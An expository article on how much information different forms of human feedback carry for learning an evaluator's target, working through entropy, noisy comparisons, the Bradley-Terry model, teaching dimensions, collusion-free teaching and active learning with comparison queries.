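# How much oversight information different forms of human feedback can carry

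## Feedback as a channel from evaluator to learner

Human feedback is the information that people give an AI system about how they want it to behave. Developers use it when nobody can write the wanted behaviour down as a rule, such as what makes one explanation clearer than another. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the system's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements as a number, and training pushes the system towards outputs with high numbers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) lists ten types of feedback that such methods can use, including corrections and natural language. In practice, most RLHF for language models relies on people picking the better of two outputs, which *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz,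 Lindner et al., 2024) calls "just a very limited way to provide feedback".

Suppose somebody asks an assistant why the Earth has seasons, and it wrongly replies that the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer. The real cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis. The evaluator, the person who gives the feedback, can respond in several ways. She can read this reply next to another that mentions the tilt and pick the better one (a comparison). She can give the reply 2 out of 10 (a score). She can write that the claim about distance is false (a critique), and if she also fixes the sentence, she has made a correction. Or she can ignore the reply and write a good answer herself (a demonstration). Usage varies, and in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, "critique" often means a bare good-or-bad verdict on one output.

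The learner is the system that has to infer from these responses what the evaluator wants, including for questions she never saw. Researchers often express this target as a reward function, which assigns each behaviour a number, higher for better. The learner starts with a hypothesis class, the set of targets it treats as possible, and each query (one request for feedback) can rule some of them out. It has to identify the right target before the evaluators' time runs out. Even easy judgements can take a lot of time. Yinglun Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023) reports that labelling the pictures in the ImageNet collection took 48,940 annotators more than two years.

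### Counting in bits

A real target has too much detail to count, so this example considers only the length of the seasons answer. The evaluator accepts any answer up to some limit and rejects anything longer. The learner knows only that the limit is a whole number of words from 1 to 1,024, each equally likely.

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied the standard measure of such uncertainty, entropy. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

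H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain. With N possibilities it is largest when all are equally likely, and then it equals log₂ N. For the length limit that makes log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which an answer reduces this uncertainty: the entropy of the target before the answer, minus the entropy that remains after it. One can also compute it from the other end, as the entropy of the answer minus the part that would remain even for someone who knew the target:

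I(target; answer) = H(target) − H(target given answer) = H(answer) − H(answer given target)

The number of possible answers limits how much information any form of feedback can carry. An answer with k possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ k bits, so it cannot remove more than that much uncertainty. A comparison without ties carries at most 1 bit, a ten-point score at most 3.3 bits, and a full ranking of four replies (24 possible orders) at most 4.6 bits.

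So the learner needs at least ten yes-or-no answers to find the length limit. A simpler counting argument gives the same result. Nine answers have only 512 possible combinations, so some of the 1,024 candidate limits would produce the same answers, and the learner could not tell them apart. Ten answers are enough if they are all correct. The learner asks whether 513 words would be acceptable, eliminates half the candidates, and repeats this with the middle of the remaining range until one candidate is left.

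The number of possible answers sets only an upper limit on how much information an answer carries. If the learner first asks whether 1,024 words would be acceptable, only one candidate in 1,024 predicts a yes, so the answer is almost certainly no and carries about 0.01 bits on average. Information can also be lost when feedback is recorded. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in some early work on language models, evaluators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which can carry up to 3 bits, but the developers kept only which response was better before training the reward model.

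### When some answers are wrong

Errors reduce the information a channel carries by much more than their frequency suggests. In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. It transmits 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because the receiver cannot tell which digits are wrong. If the line is so noisy that its output is random, about half the digits are still right, but it transmits no information.

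Suppose each of the evaluator's yes-or-no answers is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Each answer can then carry at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If the evaluator is right 70% of the time, H(0.3) is about 0.8813, which leaves at most about 0.1187 bits per answer. Finding the length limit with near certainty therefore takes at least 10 ÷ 0.1187 answers on average, or about 85, compared with ten from a perfect evaluator.

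| Share of answers that are right | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers to settle 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 85 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 345 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 1,384 |

*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) uses this reasoning to bound the number of noisy comparisons needed to sort a list or to find an item's place in one. Accepting some risk of a wrong result reduces that number only slightly. A lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) implies that a searcher who tolerates a 5% chance of failure saves about 5% of the comparisons when the list is long.

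The obvious remedy for noise is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) uses this method as a benchmark. It requires many answers. In the length problem, the learner would have to ask each of its ten questions 39 times, for a total of 390 answers, to have a 95% chance of finding the right limit. Majority voting uses as many answers on a question that is already clear as on one still in doubt. Better strategies keep a running probability for every candidate and choose the next question to split the remaining uncertainty. Wang and colleagues build a sorting method on noisy searches, and for long lists it needs about twice as many comparisons as their lower bound.

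All of this assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data can reflect evaluators mistaking confidence for correctness. An evaluator who reliably makes this mistake will still make it on the 39th judgment, so collecting more judgments from them does not remove the error.

### A model of noisy comparisons

A flat 30% error rate is a simplification. People seldom err between a good answer and a dreadful one, and often between two decent ones. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with this property in 1952, and it has become "the backbone of reward modeling", as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* puts it. Each output y has a hidden reward r(y), and the probability that the evaluator prefers A to B depends on the gap:

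P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With no reward gap between two options, the evaluator is equally likely to choose either. A gap of 0.85 corresponds to the evaluator in the worked example, who is right 70% of the time, and a gap of 3 corresponds to one who is right 95% of the time. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

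The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward leaves each probability unchanged, and no number of comparisons can fix the zero point of the scale. The formula also creates a tradeoff in choosing which pairs to show. Answers are mostly noise when the rewards are close, and reliable but often predictable to the learner when they are very unequal. The useful queries lie between these extremes, where the learner is unsure of the answer but the evaluator is not.

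The noise level in the worked example is common in research. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 300,000 comparisons in which simulated Bradley–Terry noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. The results still followed the trend the theory predicted, with a slightly looser fit, though the theory expects noise to increase the number of comparisons needed before the trend begins. The simulated noise followed the Bradley–Terry model by construction, but human judgments may not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the model as a local approximation rather than as a claim that human values really are a single number.

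### Who chooses the examples

So far the learner has chosen its own questions. The number needed changes a great deal if someone else chooses them, or if nobody does. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how much, using a continuous version of the length problem in which the learner must find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 from perfectly labeled examples.

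If the learner sees answers of random lengths, each marked acceptable or too long, it can conclude only that the limit lies between the longest accepted answer and the shortest rejected one. With n examples, the typical gap between neighbouring lengths is 1/n of the range, so locating the limit to one part in a thousand takes on the order of 1,000 examples.

A learner that chooses its queries can halve the interval with each one, so it needs about 10 labels. To reach an error of ε in this problem, a learner needs about 1/ε labels if the examples are random and about log(1/ε) if it chooses the queries. The label complexity of a problem is the number of labels a learner needs when it chooses the queries.

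A teacher who already knows the target, here a length limit, needs two examples: one answer just inside the limit, marked acceptable, and one just outside it, marked too long. Two are enough no matter how finely length is measured. The teaching dimension of a class of targets is the smallest number of examples that lets such a teacher convey any target in the class.

Two yes-or-no labels can convey 10 bits without violating the arithmetic above because the teacher also picks which lengths to show. Picking one of 1,024 lengths can carry 10 bits by itself, and the labels carry only a small part of the message. Zhu and colleagues describe teaching as a kind of coding, in which the teacher encodes the target as a set of examples and the learning algorithm decodes it. When the learner chooses the examples itself, only the labels can give it new information.

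When examples are drawn at random, the standard measure of difficulty is the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the largest number of inputs that a hypothesis class can label in every possible pattern of yes and no. The number of random examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to it. The number of candidates is a poor guide, because a continuous length limit allows infinitely many, which makes log₂ N useless. Rules that set only a maximum length have a VC dimension of 1, because they can accept or reject any one answer but cannot accept the longer of two answers and reject the shorter. Adding an unknown minimum length raises the VC dimension to 2, because the rules can then label two answers in all four patterns but cannot accept the shortest and longest of three answers while rejecting the middle one.

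The large savings from letting a learner choose its queries may not hold for complex or noisy problems. Yinglun Zhu points out that most guarantees of such savings assume simple hypothesis classes and little noise. He recovers the exponential saving without the low-noise assumption by letting the learner abstain on uncertain cases for a penalty. An assistant that must answer every question may not be able to abstain.

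### Capacity, relevance and time

Suppose the evaluator now writes a demonstration, 200 words on the seasons. Shannon put the redundancy of English at roughly 50%, meaning that the structure of the language fixes about half of what anyone writes. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry 4.75 bits per character; half of that is about 2.4, and 200 words run to some 1,200 characters. The demonstration thus holds something like 2,800 bits. (The estimate ignores structure over more than about eight letters, so the true figure is lower.)

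Very little of this concerns the length limit. The learner started with 10 bits of uncertainty about the limit, so no message could remove more than that, and this one removes much less. If the learner can conclude only that 200 words are acceptable, it can rule out limits from 1 to 199, which leaves 825 candidates and 9.7 bits of uncertainty. Nearly everything else in the text is wording, such as whether to open with the tilt or with midsummer in Australia, and whether to write "because" or "since". Some of it does bear on other parts of the target, such as getting the cause right, but the choice between versions that the evaluator would have liked equally reveals nothing. Shannon could treat meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem because a telephone company has to deliver every word, whereas a learner needs only the part of the message that depends on the target.

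Short answers can also be irrelevant to what the feedback is meant to teach. A comparison between two replies of the same length has the same capacity as any other comparison, but it carries no information about the length limit.

The evaluator's time does not closely track either quantity. Lambert observes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which is much of the reason for using comparisons even though each carries at most one bit. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues for richer forms, because scores are more expressive than comparisons and language can convey a great deal per evaluation, though turning language into a reward model is hard. Kaufmann and colleagues note that rankings of several outputs yield more information than pairs but demand more mental effort. However, the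 evaluator has to read the question and its background only once, and a larger set of options spreads that effort.

The information a learner gains from a piece of feedback also depends on what earlier feedback has left uncertain. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In one of its experiments, demonstrations provided a lot of information at first and then little more, while comparisons eventually provided more in total, but less efficiently.

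The quantity that matters for supervision is oversight bandwidth, the useful information about the target delivered per unit of the evaluator's time. The timings in this example are invented. A one-minute comparison from the 70%-accurate evaluator delivers at most 0.12 bits a minute. A ten-minute critique that rules out seven-eighths of the candidates delivers 3 bits, or 0.3 bits a minute. The 200-word demonstration takes twenty minutes and delivers less than 0.02 bits a minute about the length limit, although its text contains 2,800 bits. If the critique took half an hour instead, it would deliver 0.1 bits a minute, less than the comparison's maximum.

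## The fewest examples a teacher needs

In the length problem, a teacher who knew the target needed two examples. A learner choosing its own queries needed ten, and one given random examples needed about a thousand. Length limits are unusually easy to teach. Some other targets are just as easy to state but take a thousand examples to teach, unless the learner makes assumptions about how the teacher chooses the examples.

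### Teaching sets

A teaching set for a target is a set of correctly labelled examples that fits this target and no other member of the hypothesis class. The teaching dimension of a class H is the size of the smallest teaching set for the target that needs the most examples:

TD(H) = max over targets h in H of min { size of S : h is the only member of H that fits S }

Goldman and Kearns named the measure in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1991), and Shinohara and Miyano published the same idea that year.

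The learner in this definition rules out every candidate that contradicts an example and stops when one is left, without considering why the teacher chose those examples. If the limit is 200 words, an accepted answer of 200 words rules out every lower limit, and a rejected answer of 201 words rules out every higher one. These two examples would be enough even with a million candidate limits, whereas a learner choosing its own queries would need about 20 labels.

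Suppose the evaluator objects to at most one word from a list of 1,000, and each example gives the learner one word with her verdict on it. If she objects to "utilise", one example conveys the whole rule, because no other candidate rule bans that word. If she objects to nothing, the learner needs all 1,000 examples, because after 999 acceptable words she might still ban the last one. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) give the general result in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* that the class of all single points plus the empty set has a teaching dimension equal to the number of points.

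The VC dimension of this class is only 1, since no rule in it can ban two words. The VC dimension governs how many random examples a learner needs to be approximately right, and a learner that assumes nothing is banned is wrong about at most one word in 1,000 before seeing any examples. The teaching dimension is instead the number of examples a teacher needs to identify the exact rule when that rule is the hardest one to teach. If all 1,001 rules were equally likely, the teacher would need just under two examples on average.

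A teacher can also need far fewer examples than the VC dimension. Ten independent yes-or-no requirements combine into 1,024 rules with a VC dimension of 10. If we add a test case for each rule that only that rule accepts, the VC dimension stays at 10, but a teacher can now convey any rule by showing its test case. Goldman and Kearns proved that classes with a teaching dimension of 1 can have an arbitrarily large VC dimension.

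### What the choice of example carries

As the length problem showed, a teacher's message can sit almost entirely in which examples she picks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues count the possible picks to limit what chosen examples can convey. There are 2^d × C(n, d) ways to pick d examples out of n and label them, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d things from n. So d examples carry at most

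d + log₂ C(n, d) bits.

With 1,024 possible lengths, one example can carry 11 bits and two can carry almost 21. Specifying a length limit takes only 10 bits, so one example would be enough on capacity alone. The learner that only rules out candidates leaves about half of its examples' capacity unused.

The evaluator with no objections needs 1,000 examples because each acceptable word rules out only one candidate, and no example available to her in this class rules out more. Those examples can carry at least 1,000 bits, but identifying the right candidate takes only about 10, so capacity isn't the bottleneck.

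### Examples used as a code

Teacher and learner could use the spare capacity to cheat by agreeing on a code beforehand, which researchers call collusion. They could number all 1,024 length limits in any order and let a correctly labelled answer of i words stand for the i-th limit. One example would then convey any limit. The same trick works for any class with no more targets than possible examples, however complicated the targets are. It makes the number of examples meaningless as a measure of difficulty, because each example only identifies an item on the list and all the content is in the prior agreement.

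In 1996, Goldman and Mathias proposed the condition usually used to rule out collusion between teacher and learner. The examples must carry correct labels, and a learner that infers a target from its teaching set must still infer that target when it sees further examples that fit the target.

The codebook breaks the second requirement. If a 37-word answer stands for a limit of 812 words and a 40-word answer for a limit of 95, both answers are acceptable under either limit. A learner shown both answers, marked acceptable, must infer 812, because it would infer 812 from the 37-word answer alone and the 40-word answer is consistent with that limit. By the same reasoning it must also infer 95, but it cannot infer both.

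Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching*, report that some recent papers describe the condition as unnatural for certain applications and propose other safeguards. One is that adding candidates to the class should never reduce the number of examples needed for teaching. Another is that no target's teaching set should be contained in another target's. But the original condition seems hard to give up for human feedback, because evaluators keep adding examples, and a learner that dropped the right target after seeing one more true example would be of little use.

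### Learners that expect to be taught

Even without an agreed codebook, the learner can assume that the teacher chose the examples on purpose. Several models are built on this assumption, and they differ in how much the learner has to know about the teacher.

Recursive teaching works in rounds. Each round finds the targets that are easiest to teach, gives each its smallest teaching set, and removes them from the class. The remaining targets may then need fewer examples, because there are fewer alternatives to rule out. The rounds continue until the class is empty. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set used in any round. For the banned word, the first round removes every rule that bans something, with one example each. Only "no objection" is left, and it needs no examples. The maximum number of examples falls from 1,000 to 1, but the learner has to know the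 order of removal, which here amounts to treating silence as approval.

A halving argument keeps this number small for every finite class. If a teacher repeatedly picks an example on which the remaining candidates disagree and keeps only those that fit the rarer label, each step at least halves the pool. Some target therefore has a teaching set of at most log₂ N examples, where N is the number of candidates. The same argument applies to the rest once that target is removed, so the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds log₂ N, as *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) notes. A teacher whose learner knows the order of removal thus never needs more examples than perfect halving would, even for classes where no learner could find questions that halve the candidates.

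Preference-based teaching replaces the order of removal with a ranking of all the candidates, fixed in advance. The learner picks the highest-ranked candidate that fits the examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that for finite classes this needs exactly as many examples as recursive teaching. Its advantage is with infinite classes. If length were continuous, there would always be another limit slightly higher or lower, so no finite set of examples could single out one limit. Recursive teaching could then never start, but a learner that ranks strict limits above lax ones would need only one example, the longest acceptable answer.

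The ranking can replace many examples. Suppose the evaluator accepts a range of lengths and a range of reading ages, so her target is a rectangle. A teacher can show a learner that only crosses off candidates two opposite corners of the rectangle and four near misses, one just beyond each side. A learner that prefers the smallest rectangle needs only the two corners, which are the shortest answer at the lowest reading age and the longest at the highest.

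No-clash teaching, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, drops the single ranking and requires only that no two targets clash. Two targets clash if each fits the other's teaching set. The Goldman–Mathias condition rules out clashes because the learner could receive both teaching sets together and would then have to settle on both targets. If no targets clash, the learner can look for a target that fits every example it has seen and whose teaching set is among those examples, and there is never more than one. The no-clash teaching dimension is therefore the fewest examples that any teaching model can use while satisfying the condition.

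In an adapted version of one of the paper's small cases, a plant flowers in two consecutive seasons and the learner has to find out which. A learner that only rules out pairs that contradict the examples needs two examples. Under no-clash teaching, the teacher names only the first season, so "summer" means summer and autumn. The learner can rule out spring and summer because the teacher would have said "spring" for that pair. No fixed ranking of the pairs can do this, because each pair would have to outrank the one before it all the way round the year, which is impossible.

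Independent requirements are harder to compress. With m of them, a cross-off learner needs m examples and a learner with a ranking also needs m, whereas no-clash teaching needs m/2, rounded up. For two requirements, A and B, one example is enough:

- The target imposes neither: show that A is not required.
- Only A: show that B is not required.
- Only B: show that B is required.
- Both: show that A is required.

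The teacher's choice between showing A and showing B carries one bit, and the label carries the other. But the learner can decode this only if it knows what the teacher would have shown for every target, including targets the teacher never taught. That is far more than the cross-off learner has to know, and it is close to sharing a codebook with the teacher.

### Does the VC dimension cap the teacher's examples?

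The banned-word example shows that the teaching dimension can exceed the VC dimension, which measures how hard a class is to learn from random data. Zilles and coauthors found, however, that the recursive teaching dimension is no larger than the VC dimension for many natural classes, including every class of VC dimension 1.

The recursive teaching dimension can be larger than the VC dimension. Manfred Warmuth found a small example, a class of ten rules over five points arranged in a circle. Five of the rules accept two neighbouring points, and the other five accept two neighbours plus the point opposite them. The class has a VC dimension of 2 and a recursive teaching dimension of 3. No-clash teaching needs only 2 examples.

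| Hypothesis class | Learner picks queries | Teaching dimension | Recursive or preference-based | No-clash | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit from 1 to 1,024 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At most one banned word in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten independent requirements | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Warmuth's class | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The result proved for all finite classes is weaker. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, showed that the recursive teaching dimension grows at most with the square of the VC dimension d. The best earlier bound was exponential. The no-clash dimension is never larger than the recursive one, so the same bound applies to it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues quote this bound as roughly 39.4d² − 3.6d, which is about 150 examples for d = 2.

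Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, assert that the no-clash teaching dimension of every finite class is at most its VC dimension. Their construction works in rounds. For a class of VC dimension d, each round finds all sets of d labelled examples that fit exactly one remaining candidate. Each such set becomes that candidate's teaching set, and the candidates that received one leave the pool before the next round. Two candidates can't clash, because whichever left first had a teaching set that fitted nothing else in the pool. In their example, a class of ten rules over four points, the pool is empty after four rounds.

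The proof has a serious gap. It needs every round to find at least one set of d examples that fits only one candidate, and Liu and Li argue that otherwise the VC dimension would be higher than d. Warmuth's class, which has a VC dimension of 2, is a counterexample. Its five points form ten pairs, each with four possible labellings, and every one of those 40 labelled pairs fits two or three candidates, so the first round removes nothing. Removing candidates in rounds is also recursive teaching, so the argument would prove that the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, but Warmuth's class has a recursive teaching dimension of 3.

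So the preprint doesn't settle the question for finite classes in general, but the bound may well be true. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the classes known to exceed the bound under recursive teaching, and no-clash teaching stayed within it on all of them. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, October 2026) still lists the general question as open. It proves the bound for one family: networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, where each target is a point together with its neighbours. Two examples are enough for this family, whereas the best earlier upper limit was five.

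The problem is easier without the Goldman–Mathias condition. Simon and Telle describe a model that uses the alternative safeguards, in which the teacher never needs more examples than the smaller of the VC dimension and the recursive teaching dimension.

Sample compression is a closely related problem. A compressor is given a set of labelled examples and must keep a few from which a decoder can recover every label in the set. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that on the order of d² log² d examples and a short string of extra bits are always enough, where the previous bound was exponential in d. A multi-agent AI system found the proof autonomously. Unlike a teacher who can invent examples, a compressor must choose from the set it is given, so it may need four examples to convey a rectangle, one for each side, where the teacher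 could show two corners. The decoder is also allowed to rely on a code. Kirkpatrick and colleagues show that for an odd number of independent requirements, five or more, the best compression uses fewer examples than any teacher can under the Goldman–Mathias condition.

### Evaluators as teachers

All these counts assume a teacher who knows the target exactly, knows which candidates the learner is considering, and can find the best examples. They are theorems about ideal teachers, so they don't show whether people tend to pick informative cases. But we can work out what happens when each assumption fails.

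The most important factor is whether the evaluator knows the target. She may recognise that an answer is too long without having a number in mind. To show the learner the two examples on either side of her limit, she first has to find it, which takes ten judgements if she repeatedly halves the range. The learner would have asked her for the same ten judgements, so showing it only two examples saves her no time. If she already knows that her limit is 200 words, she can say so in one sentence and needs no examples.

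Teaching by example is useful between these extremes, when someone can quickly produce an informative example but can't state the rule behind it. An editor who can't define condescension may still be able to write two versions of a sentence, one condescending and one not.

A subtler problem is that the teacher may not know the learner's hypothesis class. A teaching set is guaranteed to rule out only the alternatives the teacher considered. Suppose an evaluator wants to teach a 200-word limit, so she accepts a 200-word answer and rejects a 201-word answer that also has a different closing remark. A learner that considers only length will infer the limit, but one that also considers rules about closing remarks can explain both verdicts without it. To prevent this, she would have to keep everything except length the same or add an example to rule out each alternative explanation, and she can't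 list all the explanations a large language model might consider.

In the more sophisticated models, the teacher also has to know how the learner ranks the possible limits. If she shows the longest acceptable answer, a learner that prefers strict limits infers a limit of 200 words, while one that prefers lax limits infers 1,024.

Finding the best examples is hard even for a computer given a full list of the class. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that deciding whether one example per target is enough for no-clash teaching is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless many other notoriously hard problems have one too. Khazaliya and Kuske found the same for their planar networks. Checking whether some fixed number of examples, say three, is enough for recursive teaching is much easier. But *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (Manurangsi, 2023) showed that, under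 a standard assumption about computation, computing the exact dimension takes time that grows like n to a multiple of log n, which is no better than brute force. An evaluator doesn't need the best possible set, and a decent one may be easy to find, but the counts in the table are still a poor forecast of how many examples she will use.

Mistakes do more damage in a minimal teaching set than in a large sample, because a minimal set has no redundant examples. If the evaluator wrongly accepts the 201-word answer, the learner rules out the true limit of 200 and keeps every limit from 201 to 1,024. If she misjudges her own limit by 20 words, the learner's estimate is off by exactly 20 words, and no other example reveals the error.

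*Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) studies learners that sometimes misjudge whether a candidate fits an example. The teacher looks for a set of examples that gives such a learner a high probability of choosing a candidate close enough to the target, rather than a guarantee of identifying the target itself. The paper provides an algorithm that computes this probability for any proposed set. The algorithm needs the full list of candidates and the learner's error rates, but an evaluator judging a language model's answers has neither.

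## What comparisons add to yes-or-no labels

An evaluator who can't choose ideal examples can still answer questions about examples the learner chooses. Active learning is the study of learners that choose their own queries, usually from a pool of existing material, such as 1,000 answers an assistant has already written. The simplest query is a request for a label, a yes-or-no verdict on one answer. A learner can use labels to find a limit on acceptable length quickly, but labels can fail badly when acceptability depends on two qualities.

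### A thousand answers on a circle

Suppose the learner describes every answer by two numbers, x₁ for length and x₂ for reading age, and the evaluator's reward is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

She accepts an answer when f(x) is zero or more. The learner can measure x₁ and x₂ but doesn't know the weights or the constant. The acceptable answers lie in a half-plane, the region on one side of a straight line (or in a half-space, if each answer is described by three or more numbers).

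In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, Dasgupta (2004) put all the points on a circle, where a line can separate any one point from all the others. So the evaluator might object to exactly one of the 1,000 answers, or to none, and a label of "acceptable" gives information only about the answer it is attached to. This is a geometric version of the banned-word problem, and it can also take 1,000 labels. Even if the learner may get k of the answers wrong, a similar example requires a number of labels proportional to 1,000/k.

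Many lines take far fewer labels to find. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) gives a method whose label count depends on how lopsided the split is. If the line cuts off 100 of the 1,000 answers as unacceptable, random picks hit one of them after about ten labels, and two binary searches then find where the unacceptable stretch begins and ends, for about 30 labels in all. A learner can need many more when nearly every answer is acceptable. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) proves that, for pools of random points with d coordinates each, a learner can need roughly d/p labels, up to logarithmic factors, if the target cuts off a fraction p of the points. Serious failures of a decent assistant are rare, so separating them from acceptable answers can take many labels.

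### Finding the worst answer

Now let the learner also ask which of two answers is better, meaning which has the higher f. On the circle, f has a simple shape. It falls steadily from its highest point to its lowest and then rises steadily back. The learner can use this to find the worst of the 1,000 answers (assuming no ties):

1. Compare two neighbours. Start at the better one and go round the circle towards the worse one. Quality now falls to its lowest point, rises to its highest, and falls back to the start.
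2. Compare the answer in the middle of the remaining stretch with the one after it. If the next one is better, quality is rising there, so the worst answer is the middle one or an earlier one.
3. If the next one is worse, quality is falling, which could be the first descent or the last. Compare the middle answer with the starting answer. If the middle one is worse, this is the first descent and the worst answer lies further on, so the middle answer becomes the new start. If it is better, this is the last descent and the worst answer lies further back.
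4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the stretch that remains.

Each pass takes at most two comparisons and halves the stretch, so ten passes are enough for 1,000 answers. Including the opening comparison, the learner needs at most 21 comparisons to find the worst answer. It then asks the evaluator to label that answer. If she accepts it, she accepts everything. If she rejects it, and the line cuts off at most one point, the learner has found that point. The whole process takes at most 22 responses from the evaluator instead of 1,000.

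The same approach works for a line that cuts off any number of points. The learner finds the best answer as well as the worst and asks for labels on both. If the labels differ, it uses more label queries to run a binary search along each side of the circle. This takes at most 63 queries in total.

A label and a comparison each give a one-bit answer, but they carry very different amounts of information. If all 1,001 possibilities are equally likely, the first label will almost certainly be an acceptance, so it carries only about 0.01 bits, like the question about a 1,024-word answer. A comparison of two neighbours has roughly even odds, and either result eliminates about half the circle, so it carries nearly a full bit. Comparisons take longer because the evaluator has to read two answers, but 21 comparisons require at most 42 readings.

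The saving depends on the assumption that reward is a weighted sum. If the 1,000 rewards could be any numbers, finding the worst answer would take 999 comparisons, because each of the other 999 answers has to win a comparison before the learner can rule it out.

### Inference dimension

*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a general theory of how many labels a learner can infer from the answers it already has.

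With labels alone, a learner that has seen three acceptable points in the plane can infer that every point inside their triangle is acceptable. On a circle this is useless, because no point of a circle lies inside a triangle formed by others. Comparisons let the learner reach further. Let q be the worst of several acceptable answers, and let p and r be two others. Draw a wedge with its corner at q and its sides running through p and r. Any point x in the wedge can be written as

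x = q + α(p − q) + β(r − q), with α and β zero or more,

and since f is a weighted sum,

f(x) = f(q) + α(f(p) − f(q)) + β(f(r) − f(q)).

The evaluator has accepted q and judged p and r to be better than q, so no term on the right is negative, and the learner can mark x acceptable without asking about it. The wedge extends without limit away from q, so it covers the whole arc of the circle between p and r on that side.

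The algorithm for the plane applies this inference in rounds:

1. Draw 30 answers at random from those still unlabelled, and ask for their labels.
2. Use at most 30 comparisons to find the worst acceptable answer and the best unacceptable one.
3. Draw the widest wedge from each of these two through the other sampled answers with the same label.
4. Infer the label of every answer inside either wedge, discard those answers, and start again with the rest.

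Each round has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining answers, so the expected number of rounds grows with log n, where n is the size of the pool.

To extend the method beyond the plane, Kane and colleagues define the inference dimension. It is the smallest number k such that, in any set of k points and for any target, the answers to all queries about the other points determine the label of at least one point. For a cut-off on a line, k is 3 even with labels alone. For half-planes, it is infinite with labels alone, because of the circle, and 5 with comparisons. It is easier to show that k is at most 7 for half-planes with comparisons. Among seven points, at least four share a label. Suppose those four are acceptable. From the worst of them, the other three all lie in directions along which f does not fall, so one of the three lies between the other two and inside their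 wedge, which means its label follows from the answers about the other points.

A symmetry argument then shows that the learner can infer most other labels from a small sample. Among any k or more points, the learner can infer at least one from the rest. Starting with 4k + 1 random points, it can therefore set aside inferable points one by one until fewer than k are left, so at least 3k + 1 of the points are inferable from the others. Since a new point is drawn in the same way as the 4k sampled ones, the learner can infer its label with a probability of at least three-quarters. Sorting each sample by comparisons takes on the order of k log k queries, so the total is on the order of k log k × log n.

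The guarantee is useful only for large pools. The algorithm for the plane uses 60 queries a round and an expected two rounds or fewer per halving, so it may need about 1,200 queries for 1,000 answers, which is more than labelling them all. For a million answers, it may need only about 2,400.

### Three dimensions and more

In the plane, the logarithmic count holds for any set of points. Kane and colleagues prove that it fails in three or more dimensions. They construct n points in three-dimensional space and n + 1 targets, each of which rejects one point or none. The accepted points keep the same order of quality under every target, so any comparison that leaves out the rejected point gets the same answer as if no point were rejected. The learner therefore has to include every point in some query. Since a comparison includes only two points, 1,000 points take at least 500 queries.

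The construction needs extraordinary distances. Each point has to lie several times further out than the one before, and with a factor of eight the last of 1,000 points is more than 10⁹⁰⁰ times as far away as the first. Either of two conditions excludes such cases and restores a logarithmic count:

- **Bounded bit-length.** The coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to N, so each point takes a limited number of bits to write down.
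- **Large margin.** No point lies too close to the boundary. If the nearest point is at distance γ and the longest point has length ρ, the cost depends on log(ρ/γ), so even a very narrow margin is affordable.

The proof for bounded bit-length is a counting argument. It starts by sorting the acceptable points from worst to best and taking the step from each point to the next. Each extra point doubles the number of subsets of steps, but because the points have bounded whole-number coordinates, the steps in these subsets can add up to far fewer different vectors. With enough points, two subsets must therefore have the same sum. Rearranging that equation gives one of the points as the worst point plus non-negative multiples of steps between other points. Since the worst point is acceptable and each of those steps increases quality, this point must be acceptable too.

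| Target | Labels only | Labels and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on a line | log n | log n |
| Half-plane | n | log n |
| Half-space, three or more dimensions | n | n |
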